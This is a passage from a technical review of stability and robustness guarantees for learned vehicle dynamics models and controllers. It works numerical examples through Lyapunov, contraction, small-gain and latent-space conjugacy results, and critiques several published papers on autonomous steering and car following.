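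For linear Koopman models, Feng and He use a standard matrix inequality that correctly bounds the energy gain from disturbances to the latent state. Adding features can increase the best such bound, although they claim it never does. For example, suppose x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + w(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + w(t). A model with only x₁ is exact and has a gain of 10. Adding x₂ keeps the model exact but raises the gain to 10.2, because the latent state now includes another quantity that responds to w.

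In simulated path tracking, the full method had an error of 0.077 m, compared with 0.198 m for an unconstrained neural model. Requiring the Koopman model to satisfy the inequality reduced its error from 0.185 to 0.114 m. Feng and He used stronger regularization to refit models that failed, which may account for some of the improvement. They also report that the inequality held in all 500 test episodes and take this as evidence that the guarantee still holds when conditions change. However, the Koopman matrices are the same in every episode, so for that model the inequality holds either in all episodes or in none.

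### Limiting the energy of the output

An energy gain compares the whole output signal with the whole input signal. A model has energy gain at most γ if, starting from equilibrium,

∫|y|² dt ≤ γ² ∫|u|² dt

for every input. *Learning Deep Input-Output Stable Dynamics* enforces such a limit on models of the form ż = f(z) + G(z)u with output y = h(z). It uses the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality,

∇Vᵀf + |Gᵀ∇V|²/(2γ²) + ½|h|² ≤ 0,

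where V is a function that is zero at the equilibrium and never negative. The command u does not appear, so the model needs no check for each possible command.

To see why the inequality works, note that the command changes V at the rate ∇VᵀGu. For any u, this rate is at most |Gᵀ∇V|²/(2γ²) + ½γ²|u|². Together with the inequality, this gives

V̇ ≤ ½γ²|u|² − ½|y|².

V acts as stored energy, and the output's energy can come only from this store and from the input. Integrating over time gives the energy gain, plus a term 2V(z(0)) if the model does not start at equilibrium.

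If the network's f violates the inequality, the method subtracts just enough motion along ∇V to restore it, as the Lyapunov projection does. For example, if V = ½z², G = 1, h = z and γ = 2, and the network outputs the unstable motion f = 0.5z, the left side of the inequality is 0.5z² + 0.125z² + 0.5z² = 1.125z². The correction therefore changes f to 0.5z − 1.125z = −0.625z. The corrected model has a gain of 1/0.625 = 1.6, below the limit of 2.

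Another version of the projection also shrinks G and h. In the same example, it can halve both and change f only to −0.156z, which again gives a gain of 1.6. An engineer can therefore choose whether to change mainly the internal motion or the connections to the input and output. The training loss can also include γ², so that training reduces the gain as far as it can while still fitting the data.

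The output h must be zero at the equilibrium. If h were z + 0.1 in this example, the gradient of V would vanish as z approached zero, but the left side would stay near 0.005. So at z = 0.001, the correction would add a velocity of about −5.

The paper shows why such a limit is needed with an example in which an unconstrained network predicted well on a training input but produced an unbounded output for a new step input. Its main tests use a system with two stable equilibria and a glucose-insulin simulator. As with the Lyapunov projection, the theorem covers the differential equation, while the experiments solve it numerically with Euler steps.

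An energy limit still permits a brief, large output. If the input has size 1 for 100 seconds and γ = 1, the output can have size 10 for one second. An energy limit also permits jumps. The step function from the first section jumps from 0 to 1 at an input of 0.5 and has an energy gain of 2.

For a linear state-space layer, however, a limit on energy gain also limits how much the layer magnifies differences between inputs, because the difference between two outputs is the layer's response to the difference between the inputs. The layer z(t+1) = 0.9z(t) + 0.5u(t) with output z amplifies a constant input most, by a factor of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Dividing its output by 5 sets the gain to 1. An engineer can stack such layers with functions like tanh or ReLU between them, which never magnify differences. The network's gain is then at most the product of the layer gains, so four layers with a gain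 of 1.5 each give a network gain of at most 5.1.

### Limiting the difference between two rollouts

Suppose one step of a nonlinear model magnifies a difference in the state by at most g, which is below 1, and a difference in the input by at most b. If two rollouts have inputs that never differ by more than d, then

next gap ≤ g × current gap + bd.

Starting from the same state, the gap is at most bd after one step and bd(1 + g) after two. However long the rollout continues, it never exceeds

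bd/(1 − g).

With g = 0.9, b = 0.5 and an input change of d = 0.01, this limit is 0.05. After ten steps, the gap is at most 0.033. If the encoder also makes the starting states differ by 0.2, that difference adds at most 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.07 after ten steps and continues to shrink.

Two nearly identical steering commands must therefore produce nearly identical predictions, unless g is close to 1. The limit is 0.5 when g = 0.99 and 5 when g = 0.999.

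Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, stress that bounded motion can be chaotic. In a recurrent network whose activation functions level off, neighbouring rollouts can separate rapidly while staying bounded, and contraction rules out this separation.

### Weight conditions for LSTMs and GRUs

The output of an LSTM is bounded whatever its weights are, but a small change in input can still cause a large change in its prediction. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini have published conditions on the weights that guarantee stability for LSTMs and GRUs. Such conditions come from bounding how much each gate can pass on.

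An LSTM updates its memory c and its output h by

c(t+1) = f c(t) + i tanh(W_c u(t) + U_c h(t) + b_c) and h(t+1) = o tanh(c(t+1)).

The forget gate f, input gate i and output gate o depend on u and h through sigmoid functions. Since u and h are bounded, the weights determine the largest values F, I and O that the gates can reach, all below 1. Measure vectors by their largest entry and matrices by their largest row sum of absolute values. One step multiplies the old memory by at most F, and also feeds it back through h by at most I × O × ‖U_c‖. The LSTM is therefore ISS, with its biases counted as inputs, if

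F + I O ‖U_c‖ < 1.

With F = 0.9 and I = O = 0.8, ‖U_c‖ must be below 0.16.

Incremental stability needs more, because a difference in h also changes the gates. A sigmoid has a slope of at most ¼, so the forget gate changes by at most ¼‖U_f‖ times the difference in h, where U_f contains its weights on h. That change multiplies the memory, which can be as large as I/(1 − F). Define

a = I‖U_c‖ + ¼‖U_i‖ + ¼‖U_f‖ I/(1 − F),

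where U_i contains the input gate's weights on h, and U_o contains the output gate's. The LSTM is incrementally ISS if

a O < (1 − F)(1 − ¼‖U_o‖) and ‖U_o‖ < 4.

This condition is very strict for networks with long memories. With I = O = 0.8 and F = 0.9, ‖U_f‖ must be below 0.0625 even if the other recurrent weights are zero. Raising F to 0.99 makes the memory fade ten times more slowly and lowers the limit by a factor of 100, to about 0.0006.

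A GRU has no separate memory. Its state h follows

h(t+1) = k h(t) + (1 − k) tanh(Wu(t) + U(r h(t)) + b),

where the gate k decides how much of the old state to keep, and the gate r decides how much of it to use in the new proposal. Let K and R be the largest values of these gates, and let U_k and U_r contain their weights on h. A difference in h changes the new proposal by at most ρ = ‖U‖(R + ¼‖U_r‖) times as much. It also changes k, which mixes two values that can differ by at most 2. The GRU is incrementally ISS if ρ < 1 and

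½‖U_k‖ < (1 − K)(1 − ρ).

With K = 0.8 and ρ = 0.45, ‖U_k‖ must be below 0.22. If ‖U_k‖ is 0.1, each step shrinks the gap between two rollouts by at least 6%. Raising K to 0.98 lowers the limit on ‖U_k‖ to 0.022.

An engineer can penalize violations during training and check the inequality afterwards. The check uses only the weights and the permitted input range, so a network that passes is stable for all states and inputs in that range, including those between training samples. A network that fails may still be stable, because the derivation assumes that all gates take their worst-case values at the same time.

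### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, build contraction into a flexible network instead of checking it afterwards. Their model combines a linear state update with a layer of neurons w:

z(t+1) = Az + B₁w + B₂u + b_z

w = σ(C₁z + D₁₁w + D₁₂u + b_w)

y = C₂z + D₂₁w + D₂₂u + b_y

The neuron outputs w appear on both sides of the second equation, so the network must solve for values that satisfy it. The "equilibrium" in the network's name refers to this solution, not to the car coming to rest. With one neuron and σ = tanh, some weights give the equation w = tanh(2w), which has three solutions, so the model must exclude such weights. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and the network can compute them in order. An ordinary deep network has this form, with each layer feeding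 the next.

The contraction proof needs only one fact about σ, which is that its slope lies between 0 and 1. Let Δ denote a difference between two rollouts with the same input, and let v be the argument of σ. For each neuron,

Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0.

The method looks for a positive definite P and positive weights for these inequalities, one per neuron, such that ΔzᵀPΔz must fall at every step. For one state and one neuron with D₁₁ = 0, the requirement is that the matrix with rows

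(p(1 − A²), −λC₁ − pAB₁) and (−λC₁ − pAB₁, 2λ − pB₁²)

is positive definite for some positive p and λ.

One example is the model z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + 0.5 tanh(0.6z(t)). With p = λ = 1, the matrix has rows (0.75, −0.85) and (−0.85, 1.75) and determinant 0.59, so it is positive definite and the model is contracting. The model's slope always lies between 0.5 and 0.8, which confirms this. If B₁, the coefficient of tanh, is 1 instead of 0.5, the slope at zero is 1.1, so no p and λ satisfy the condition.

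Revay and colleagues avoid searching for p and λ by generating them together with the weights, as Fan and colleagues do for linear Koopman models. They start with an arbitrary matrix X and compute H = XᵀX + εI, which is always positive definite. For one state and one neuron, H is 3 × 3, and its entries give the model directly:

E = ½(H₁₁ + H₃₃), A = H₃₁/E, B₁ = H₃₂/E, λ = ½H₂₂ and C₁ = −H₂₁/λ.

If H has rows (1, −0.6, 0.5), (−0.6, 2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1), then E = 1, A = 0.5, B₁ = 0.5, λ = 1 and C₁ = 0.6, which is the contracting model above. Any other positive definite H also gives a contracting model, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust X without constraints. This family of models includes every stable linear model.

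Every contracting model in this family has a finite limit on its sensitivity to inputs, but the limit may be large. A second construction lets the engineer choose a limit γ in advance. For any two input sequences and the same starting state, it guarantees

Σ|Δy|² ≤ γ² Σ|Δu|².

This is an energy gain applied to differences. If two commands differ by 0.01 for 50 steps and γ = 10, the square root of the left side is at most 0.71. All of that difference could fall on a single step, so one prediction could change by about 71 times the difference between the commands at each step, rather than 10 times. Filters on the input and output can make the limit depend on frequency, so that a model can respond strongly to slow steering but only weakly to rapid noise.

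### What a sensitivity limit costs in accuracy

Revay and colleagues tested these networks on vibrations produced by a shaker in an F-16 aircraft on the ground. Each model had about 118,000 parameters and predicted the readings of three accelerometers. After training, they used gradient ascent to search for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output difference to input difference. The table shows the results for networks whose neurons can be computed in order, with prediction error as a percentage of the size of the true signal.

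| Guaranteed limit γ | Largest ratio found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| Contracting, no limit chosen | 91.0 | 16.2% |

A loose limit of γ = 100 reduced the largest ratio found by a third and raised the error by only one percentage point. Reducing γ from 20 to 10 raised the error by another 4.3 points. The aircraft structure resonates strongly, so a model with a low limit probably cannot reproduce its response at some frequencies.

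The contracting network without a chosen limit was slightly more accurate than an LSTM. The equilibrium networks were typically about a tenth as sensitive as a plain recurrent network on the F-16 benchmark, and about a hundredth as sensitive on a second benchmark, an electronic circuit with heavy process noise. Neither benchmark closely resembles driving, but the F-16 results come from a real mechanical system and compare accuracy and sensitivity directly, which the DynaNet experiments do not.

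The same approach works for networks without a state, such as image encoders. Manchester and colleagues report that networks with a sensitivity limit had an error of around 15% on handwritten digits under deliberate perturbations of size 5, compared with 50–60% for the other networks.

Contraction also helps a model recover from a wrong starting state. Revay and colleagues trained a contracting network to estimate the 51 state variables of a simulated reaction from one measurement and a known input at the boundary. Its estimate started at 0 while the true state was 1, and the error quickly decayed. An ordinary simulation from the same start did not converge to the true state. The network's error shrank because the network received the measurement at every step, even though the reaction was not contracting.

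### When a valid bound is too loose to use

If a planner has to distinguish manoeuvres whose lateral velocities differ by 0.2 m/s, a guarantee that steering noise moves the prediction by at most 0.05 m/s is useful. A guarantee of at most 10 m/s may also be correct, but it is too loose to help the planner choose between those manoeuvres.

Multiplying the limits of separate layers often produces such bounds. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies one input by 10 and the other by 0.1, and after a ReLU, the second layer multiplies the first value by 0.1 and the other by 10. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100, although the whole network never magnifies a difference. If the network's output drives a state with g = 0.9 and the input changes by 0.01, the product gives a limit of 100 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 10 on the change in the state, while the true limit is 0.1.

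A large bound can therefore mean that the model is sensitive or that the bound is loose. Searching for damaging inputs helps distinguish these cases, because any pair of inputs it finds gives a lower limit on the true sensitivity. For the F-16 model with γ = 10, the search found a ratio of 8.8, so the bound is at most 14% above the true sensitivity. For γ = 100, the search reached only 60.6, and the gap could come from either a loose bound or an incomplete search.

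## From a stable latent model to the behaviour of the real vehicle

Even when the latent model is stable, the encoder, decoder, controller and car can each magnify an error. To show that the car behaves well, an engineer needs to bound the error at every stage, including the difference between the car and the model.

### From a changed image to a wrong prediction

Suppose dirt on the lens changes every image by 0.01, measured on some fixed scale. If the encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 20, its output changes by at most 0.2. Suppose also that the encoder feeds the latent model at every step, and that the model has an incremental gain of 5, as in the earlier example with g = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The latent state then changes by at most 1 in the long run. A decoder with a Lipschitz constant of 2 can double this, so the predicted lateral velocity may be wrong by

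0.01 × 20 × 5 × 2 = 2 m/s.

The latent model contributes a factor of 5 to the total gain of 200. Halving that factor would still allow an error of 1 m/s, whereas reducing the encoder's constant from 20 to 2 would lower the allowed error to 0.2 m/s.

The effect is smaller if the encoder sets only the starting state of a rollout, because the initial difference of 0.2 then shrinks by 10% per step. The predicted lateral velocity can be wrong by 0.4 m/s at the start and by 0.14 m/s after ten steps.

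| Link | What an engineer must bound |
|---|---|
| Encoder | The change in its output per change in the image, for every image the car may meet |
| Latent model | The incremental gain from its inputs to the latent state |
| Decoder | Its Lipschitz constant over the latent states that rollouts reach |
| Controller | The change in the command per change in the prediction |
| Vehicle | Its response to commands, its delays and its difference from the model |

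The last two links close the chain into a loop, because a wrong command moves the car and so changes the next image. If the product p of all the gains around the loop is below 1, the loop magnifies the original error by at most 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.8, the error of 2 m/s can grow to at most 10 m/s. This small-gain condition, which goes back to Zames, gives no bound if p is 1 or more. The loop may still be stable in that case, because the condition ignores the sign of the feedback and steering normally opposes the car's deviation.

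### Stable parts can form an unstable loop

Suppose a model of lateral velocity is z(t+1) = 0.9z(t) + u(t), and an engineer chooses the controller u = −0.8z. In the model, the loop becomes z(t+1) = 0.1z(t), so a deviation shrinks by 90% at every step. On the real car, however, each command has 2.5 times the predicted effect, perhaps because the car is travelling faster than in the training data. The real loop is

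z(t+1) = 0.9z(t) − 2.5 × 0.8z(t) = −1.1z(t),

which diverges. The model, the car without control and the model's own loop are all stable.

A closed-loop proof avoids this problem by including the mismatch. Suppose each step of the model's loop multiplies the state's size by at most g. If the car's next state is always within e of the model's, the car settles within e/(1 − g) of the target. If the mismatch instead grows with the state, up to c|z|, the proof requires g + c < 1. In the example, g is 0.1 and the extra steering effect makes c = 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the condition fails. It holds when commands have less than 2.125 times their predicted effect, although the loop is stable up to 2.375 times.

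Delay can destabilize the loop even when the model of the car is exact. If the controller acts on a measurement two steps old, the loop becomes z(t+1) = 0.9z(t) − 0.8z(t−2), and its oscillations grow by about 6% per step. A gentler controller, u = −0.3z, is stable with or without the delay, but without it removes only 40% of a deviation per step, compared with 90% for the original controller.

### Carrying a proof from the latent space to the original system

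In driving, the proof often concerns a latent state, which has different dimensions from the car's state, so the mismatch between them needs a definition. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, give two. Let E be the encoder, F(x) the true next state and G(z) the latent model's next state, with the same controller acting in both. The forward error compares two routes to the next latent state, one in which the system moves before it is encoded and one in which the latent model makes the move:

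|E(F(x)) − G(E(x))| ≤ γ for every x in a chosen region.

The backward error compares states in the original space. It requires a map E⁻¹ from latent to original states, with E(E⁻¹(z)) = z, and the condition is

|F(x) − E⁻¹(G(E(x)))| ≤ γ.

Lutkus and colleagues call these approximate conjugacy conditions. When γ = 0, the forward condition is the equation that defines a Koopman model, except that G need not be linear.

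Now let V be a Lyapunov function for the latent loop, with V(G(z)) ≤ ρV(z) for some ρ below 1, and let L be its Lipschitz constant. A forward error of γ can raise V by at most Lγ, so

V(E(F(x))) ≤ ρV(E(x)) + Lγ.

Repeating this step gives

V(E(x(t))) ≤ ρᵗV(E(x(0))) + Lγ/(1 − ρ).

The encoded state of the real system therefore approaches a region around the equilibrium, and the size of that region depends on γ. The same formula holds for the backward error, but L is then the Lipschitz constant of V(E(x)), so a steep encoder makes the bound larger.

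The result bounds E(x) but may not bound x. For example, suppose a system has x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) and x₂(t+1) = 1.1x₂(t), and the encoder keeps only x₁. The latent model z(t+1) = 0.9z(t) is stable and has no conjugacy error, yet x₂ grows without limit. Lutkus and colleagues point out that an encoder into fewer dimensions always has directions in which x can change with almost no effect on E(x). Their continuous-time theorem assumes that a certain region of original states is closed and bounded, which would exclude this encoder, but their discrete-time theorem has no such condition.

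An encoder that maps every state to zero also has no forward error if the latent model stays at zero. The forward condition does not involve the decoder, but training a decoder alongside the encoder still helps, because the decoder cannot reconstruct the state if the encoder discards everything.

### Two vehicles that must keep apart

An encoder can discard information without harm if the property to be proved does not depend on it. In their vehicle example, Lutkus and colleagues consider a controlled car that can drive in any direction and a second car that moves at constant velocity. A hand-chosen encoder reduces the six state variables of the two cars to three: their relative position in two dimensions and the heading of the controlled car. This removes the cars' absolute positions, but the distance between them can still be computed from their relative position.

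The proof uses a barrier function, the safety counterpart of a Lyapunov function. It is positive in the safe region, and the controller limits how fast it can fall. Here the barrier function is the distance minus 5, and the controller keeps it from falling faster than twice its own value per unit of time. The conjugacy error comes from an unmodelled disturbance of size at most 1 in the controlled car's motion. This error lowers the guaranteed distance from 5 to 4.5, which is the required separation.

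In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the cars together, and the controller still kept them far enough apart. The margin is neither too large nor too small because Lutkus and colleagues chose the bound on the disturbance themselves and so knew it exactly. Neither the encoder nor the latent model was learned.

### An error measured on data and an error bounded everywhere

With a learned encoder, γ is much harder to establish because it is the largest error over a whole region, while training minimizes only the average error. However, it is enough for the bound to hold in a region that the car cannot leave, rather than in every conceivable state.

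Suppose the closed-loop model maps the state z to 0.9z, and the car's next state differs from the model's by at most 0.05 whenever |z| is at most 1. In the long run, the mismatch can keep the car at most 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 from zero. This limit is inside the region where the error bound holds, so a car that starts in the region stays there and the bound continues to apply. If the mismatch can reach 0.15, the formula gives 1.5, and the car may leave the region and reach states where the error has no known bound.

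Lutkus and colleagues made this check for a pole balanced on a simulated cart. A learned encoder compressed the four state variables into two, and neural networks produced the matrices of a linear-like latent model. The controller was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a linear feedback that trades off tracking error against control effort. They estimated γ = 0.0183, L = 25.6 and ρ = 0.85, which gives a limit of 3.13 for V. This is below 6.71, the largest value of V for which their estimates applied, so a pole that starts in the region V ≤ 6.71 stays there if the estimates are right.

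They evaluated γ and the Lyapunov condition on a grid, and acknowledge that this does not rigorously verify stability. The margin for error is moderate, since the argument would fail if the true γ were above 0.039, a little over twice the estimate, because the limit would then exceed 6.71. If V grows roughly with the square of distance, the guaranteed final region is about two thirds as wide as the starting region, so the theorem guarantees only a modest improvement. In simulation, the system did much better and converged to the upright position, even along directions that the encoder could not distinguish from it.

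Lutkus and colleagues gave their encoder all four state variables. A driving encoder receives images, which may not reveal the full state of the car. They leave this case to future work.

### A bounded correction to the steering

Some controllers compute the steering from a simple linear model and use a neural network only to correct it. *NeuroDOB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds such a correction to an LQR steering controller. Its network has four hidden layers of 64 units and takes as input the car's lateral and heading errors, their rates of change and the LQR controller's command. Kim and colleagues trained it to output the difference between the LQR controller's steering and that of the driver built into CarSim, a vehicle simulator.

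Kim and colleagues prove that if the correction never exceeds some limit ε, the tracking error eventually stays within a bound that depends on ε and the road's curvature. The proof treats the correction as a bounded input to a stable linear system. They assume that ε exists, but its existence follows from their architecture. The last hidden layer uses tanh, so the final weights limit the correction, as they do for an LSTM with a linear decoder. They report neither this limit nor the resulting bound on the tracking error.

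They also conclude that the network does not compromise the stability of the regulator, which goes further than the theorem. Suppose the regulator alone gives z(t+1) = 0.9z(t), and the network adds tanh(0.5z), which never exceeds 1. Near zero, each step then multiplies the state by 1.4. A car that starts close to the lane centre stays within the theorem's bound of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but it moves away from the centre until z is about 10 instead of returning to it.

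Limiting the correction's slope would prevent this. Spectral normalization sets such a limit during training by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that no layer can magnify differences, and then multiplying the output by a chosen factor s. If s is 0.05 and the correction is zero at zero, each step in the example multiplies the state by at most 0.95. In a network like NeuroDOB, the calculation must also include the rescaling by its normalization layers.

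In CarSim at 50 km/h, the correction reduced the root-mean-square lateral error from 11.0 to 1.5 cm on the training road. On a different road, it reduced the error from 3.7 to 2.3 cm, or to 1.7 cm when the training road was more like the test road. The heading error did not change in any of these tests.

The reason is that the equations of the published car model determine the heading error in a steady bend, whatever the steering. This also rules out the paper's claim that a perfect network would cancel the effect of the bend and restore asymptotic stability. With the test car's parameters, a bend disturbs the lateral and yaw equations in a ratio of about 1 to −30, while steering acts on them in a ratio of 1 to 0.85, so no steering correction can cancel both disturbances.

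Kim and colleagues also used five minutes of data from a Kia Niro driven on a highway at 80 to 90 km/h. The root-mean-square difference between the computed steering and the driver's fell from 0.78 for the regulator to 0.25 with the network. The controller did not steer the car in this test, so its mistakes could not affect the next measurement. The result shows the network can imitate a driver on gentle curves, but it is not evidence of closed-loop stability on a real car.

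### A correction that keeps learning

*Neural L1 Adaptive Control of Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (Mukherjee, Gonultas and colleagues, 2024) estimates the disturbance while the car is driving. A predictor computes the car's expected state, and the difference between the predicted and measured states updates the estimate. A low-pass filter lets only the slower part of the estimate reach the steering. These steps are standard in L1 adaptive control, and the paper adds a neural network that learns whatever the standard estimate misses.

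The stability condition is a small-gain condition,

‖G‖ × L < 1,

where L limits the size of the uncertain coefficients and G describes how the part of the disturbance that the filter fails to cancel affects the state. ‖G‖ is the L1 norm, the largest factor by which G can raise the peak of a signal. For example, let ẋ = −x + θx + u with θ unknown. If the filter responds at a rate of 2 per second, ‖G‖ is 0.5 and the condition allows any θ smaller than 2 in size. At a rate of 10 per second, ‖G‖ falls to 0.155 and the limit rises to about 6.5. A faster filter tolerates more uncertainty, but it also lets more sensor noise through to the steering.

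Mukherjee and colleagues also assume limits on the network's ideal weights and on its approximation error within a region of states, and for simplicity they set its training error to zero. They report no measured value for any of these quantities.

Their condition on the network's error on new data is also too loose. In a system with one variable, where the prediction error x̃ obeys x̃˙ = −x̃ plus the network's error, the formula allows a network error of up to 2|x̃|. But an error of 1.5x̃ makes their Lyapunov function rise. The correct limit is |x̃|, which shrinks to zero as the prediction improves, so a network with any fixed nonzero error must eventually violate it. The argument can support only convergence to a neighbourhood of zero.

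The hardware tests used F1TENTH, a small autonomous racing car. The car had to follow a circle with a radius of 2.5 m at 0.5 m/s, and then at 1 m/s with a ramp and two planks in its path. Mukherjee and colleagues also added noise to the position readings and a disturbance to the steering. The new controller completed the circle in both tests, but a linear controller, a standard L1 controller and an adaptive neural controller without the L1 filter did not.

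These tests are stronger evidence than the NeuroDOB recordings because the controller steered a real vehicle. But a motion-capture system supplied the car's position, so the tests did not include a camera encoder. At 1 m/s on this circle, the sideways acceleration is only 0.4 m/s². In one of the simulations, the car drove at 10 m/s around a circle of radius 10 m, which requires 10 m/s². This is about the limit of grip for ordinary tyres, where the linear car model behind the proof is no longer accurate.

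### Perception that fails intermittently

A fixed bound on the encoder's error is unrealistic if a detector sometimes misses the car ahead altogether. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, describe perception by its errors instead of modelling the network. The measurement is

y = C x + D w + E v,

where x is the deviation from the desired motion, w is random noise and v is a bounded bias. The matrices C, D and E switch at random between modes, such as "detected" and "missed". The chance of each mode depends only on the previous one.

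For a loop with these errors, Yan and colleagues prove that |x|², averaged over all possible sequences of noise and missed detections, stays bounded if a set of matrix inequalities has a solution. If that average is at most 1 m², the chance that the error exceeds 5 m at a given moment is at most 1 in 25. The chance that it does so at some point in a long drive can be much higher.

The inequalities depend on how long failures last as well as how often they occur. In the simulations by Yan and colleagues, the detector misses with probability 0.7 after a miss and 0.2 after a successful detection, so it fails 40% of the time. If each step multiplies the state by 0.8 when the detector works and by 1.1 when it fails, the inequalities have a solution even though the state grows during each failure.

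If the detector still fails 40% of the time, but its failures start less often and last longer, so that one miss follows another with probability 0.9, the average of |x|² grows without limit. Each further step of a failure has probability 0.9 and multiplies |x|² by 1.21. Since 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.089 is above 1, rare long failures dominate the average.

Yan and colleagues tested two controllers in 200 simulated runs of a car following another. With their time step of 0.01 seconds, the average detection failure lasts only 0.03 seconds. The tests do not cover failures lasting several seconds, which can happen when a passing lorry hides the car ahead. The controllers also use different gains in each mode, so they must register a failure immediately. During a failure, they lose the distance to the car ahead but still receive its relative speed.

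Both controllers satisfy the stability condition, but one is nearly useless. Its gains imply that an error in the following distance takes more than four minutes to halve, and noise in the speed measurement makes the commanded acceleration fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 5 m/s². The second controller also minimizes a bound on a combined measure of tracking error and control effort. It halves the distance error in about 2.6 seconds, with fluctuations below 0.2 m/s². The intelligent driver model, a widely used car-following rule, did not settle under the same conditions, and some of its runs ended in possible collisions.

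Yan and colleagues chose the noise levels, the bias and the switching probabilities instead of measuring them from a real perception system. They also simplified the cars' motion to linear equations and assumed that the leading car drives at constant speed. Their theorem shows which statistics an engineer would need to collect, and the simulation shows what would happen if those statistics had the chosen values.

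### Tracking with the network inside the loop

The three preceding results for vehicles all use linear equations for the car, with the network or the perception error as an addition. Cheng, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Tracking Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models under Input Perturbations*, put a neural model of the whole motion in the controller. The model is

x(t+1) = x(t) + h f(x(t), u(t) + w(t)),

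where h is the time step, f is a ReLU network and w is an unknown error in the command, with a known limit.

At each step, the controller computes a reachable set, which contains every state that the permitted errors could produce. It derives the set from linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output. It then chooses a command that brings the predicted state close to the target while keeping the whole set within the constraints.

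Like a rollout error, a reachable set can grow rapidly over several steps unless feedback keeps shrinking the deviations. Cheng and colleagues report a proof that such feedback exists for neural models, but their argument assumes that the upper and lower linear bounds on the network have nearly equal slopes. They support the argument with one 35-step simulation, in which the set stayed bounded with feedback and grew exponentially without it.

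They compared their controller with tube MPC, a standard robust method that replaces the network with a linear approximation at each step. They tested both on a pendulum and a Dubins car, a simplified car that moves at a chosen speed and turning rate and has no mass or tyres. Their controller reduced the average tracking error on the pendulum from 1.58 to 0.58 when command errors were large, but only from 0.35 to 0.34 when they were small. For the Dubins car, the improvement ranged from 7% to 25%.

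The robust controller tracked the target less accurately when the target lay close to the constraints. With the largest command errors, its tracking error was 0.15, compared with 0.09 for a controller that planned without accounting for those errors, but the latter violated the constraints. Computing time is another obstacle. For the Dubins car, the optimization took 2.8 seconds on average, although the controller has to choose a new command every 0.1 seconds. All of these comparisons cover only one step ahead.

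In every test, the fitted network also served as the true system, so the model had no error. For a real car, the reachable set would have to allow for errors in the network's predictions as well as in the command. If each step multiplies deviations by 0.9 and the command error adds at most 0.1, the set extends at most 1 from the planned state. A model error of up to 0.05 per step would raise this to 1.5. The wider set would be valid only if the 0.05 limit held at every state inside it, including states that do not appear in any recorded drive.

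## When a stability constraint misrepresents a vehicle

A car's position and heading can grow without limit under constant commands, and some cars become unstable above a certain speed. A model that has to be stable cannot reproduce these motions, so it may predict that a car recovers when the real one would spin.

### Position and heading do not settle

A car that drives straight at a steady 20 m/s is 2 km away after 100 seconds and 4 km away after 200. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, its distance x from the origin follows

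x(t+1) = x(t) + 2.

A car driving at a constant 20 m/s gets arbitrarily far from the origin, just as a constant bounded input produces an unbounded output in the earlier scalar system with a factor of 1. If a stability constraint lowers the factor to 0.99, the model predicts that the car never gets beyond 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 m, although its speed is still 20 m/s. It also predicts that a car parked 100 m from the origin slides back to 37 m within ten seconds.

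Heading accumulates yaw rate in the same way. Storing heading as its sine and cosine keeps the values bounded, but heading errors still build up. At 30 m/s, a constant yaw-rate error of 0.001 rad/s shifts the car's predicted position 1.5 m to one side after ten seconds and 6 m after twenty.

*An Explicit Discrete-Time Dynamic Vehicle Model with Assured Numerical Stability* (Zhan, Ge and colleagues, 2024) analyses only forward speed, lateral velocity and yaw rate, because position and heading are integrals of these three. A learned model can be divided in the same way. The network predicts the velocities under a stability constraint, and ordinary geometry converts them into position and heading. The constraint then no longer pulls the predicted position towards the origin, but position errors can still grow without limit. A constant speed error of 0.05 m/s becomes a position error of 0.5 m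 after 10 seconds and 5 m after 100 seconds.

Forward speed can also be an integrator. The command in Zhan and colleagues' model is acceleration, so a constant positive command keeps raising the speed. If the command is throttle instead, air resistance makes the speed settle when the throttle is constant, so a stability constraint on speed is appropriate.

### The speed at which an oversteering car becomes unstable

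Constraining only the velocities does not help if the velocities themselves are unstable. The linear bicycle model shows when this happens. It represents each axle as a single wheel and holds the forward speed U fixed. The sideways force on each axle is proportional to its slip angle, the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it moves. The force per radian of slip angle is the axle's cornering stiffness.

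Take a car with a mass of 1,500 kg, a yaw inertia of 2,500 kg m² and a cornering stiffness of 80,000 N/rad at each axle. Its centre of mass is 1.5 m behind the front axle and 1.2 m ahead of the rear one. With the steering straight, lateral velocity v and yaw rate r follow

v̇ = −(106.7/U)v − (U + 16/U)r

ṙ = −(9.6/U)v − (118.1/U)r.

This car oversteers, which means that it needs less steering to hold a given bend as its speed rises. The cause is that the front tyres have more leverage to turn the car (1.5 × 80,000) than the rear tyres have to resist (1.2 × 80,000). When the car slides sideways, this imbalance turns it further, and the turn adds to the slide. The tyres also damp both motions, but the damping weakens as speed rises. The car is stable as long as the product of the two damping coefficients exceeds the product of the two coupling coefficients:

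(106.7/U)(118.1/U) > (U + 16/U)(9.6/U).

This holds for U² below 1,296, so the critical speed is 36 m/s, or 130 km/h. At 30 m/s, the eigenvalues are about −0.61 and −6.88 per second, and a small deviation eventually halves every 1.1 seconds. At 40 m/s, they are about +0.31 and −5.93 per second, and the deviation eventually doubles every 2.3 seconds. If nobody corrects the steering, the deviation grows until the tyres reach their limit of grip and the car spins.

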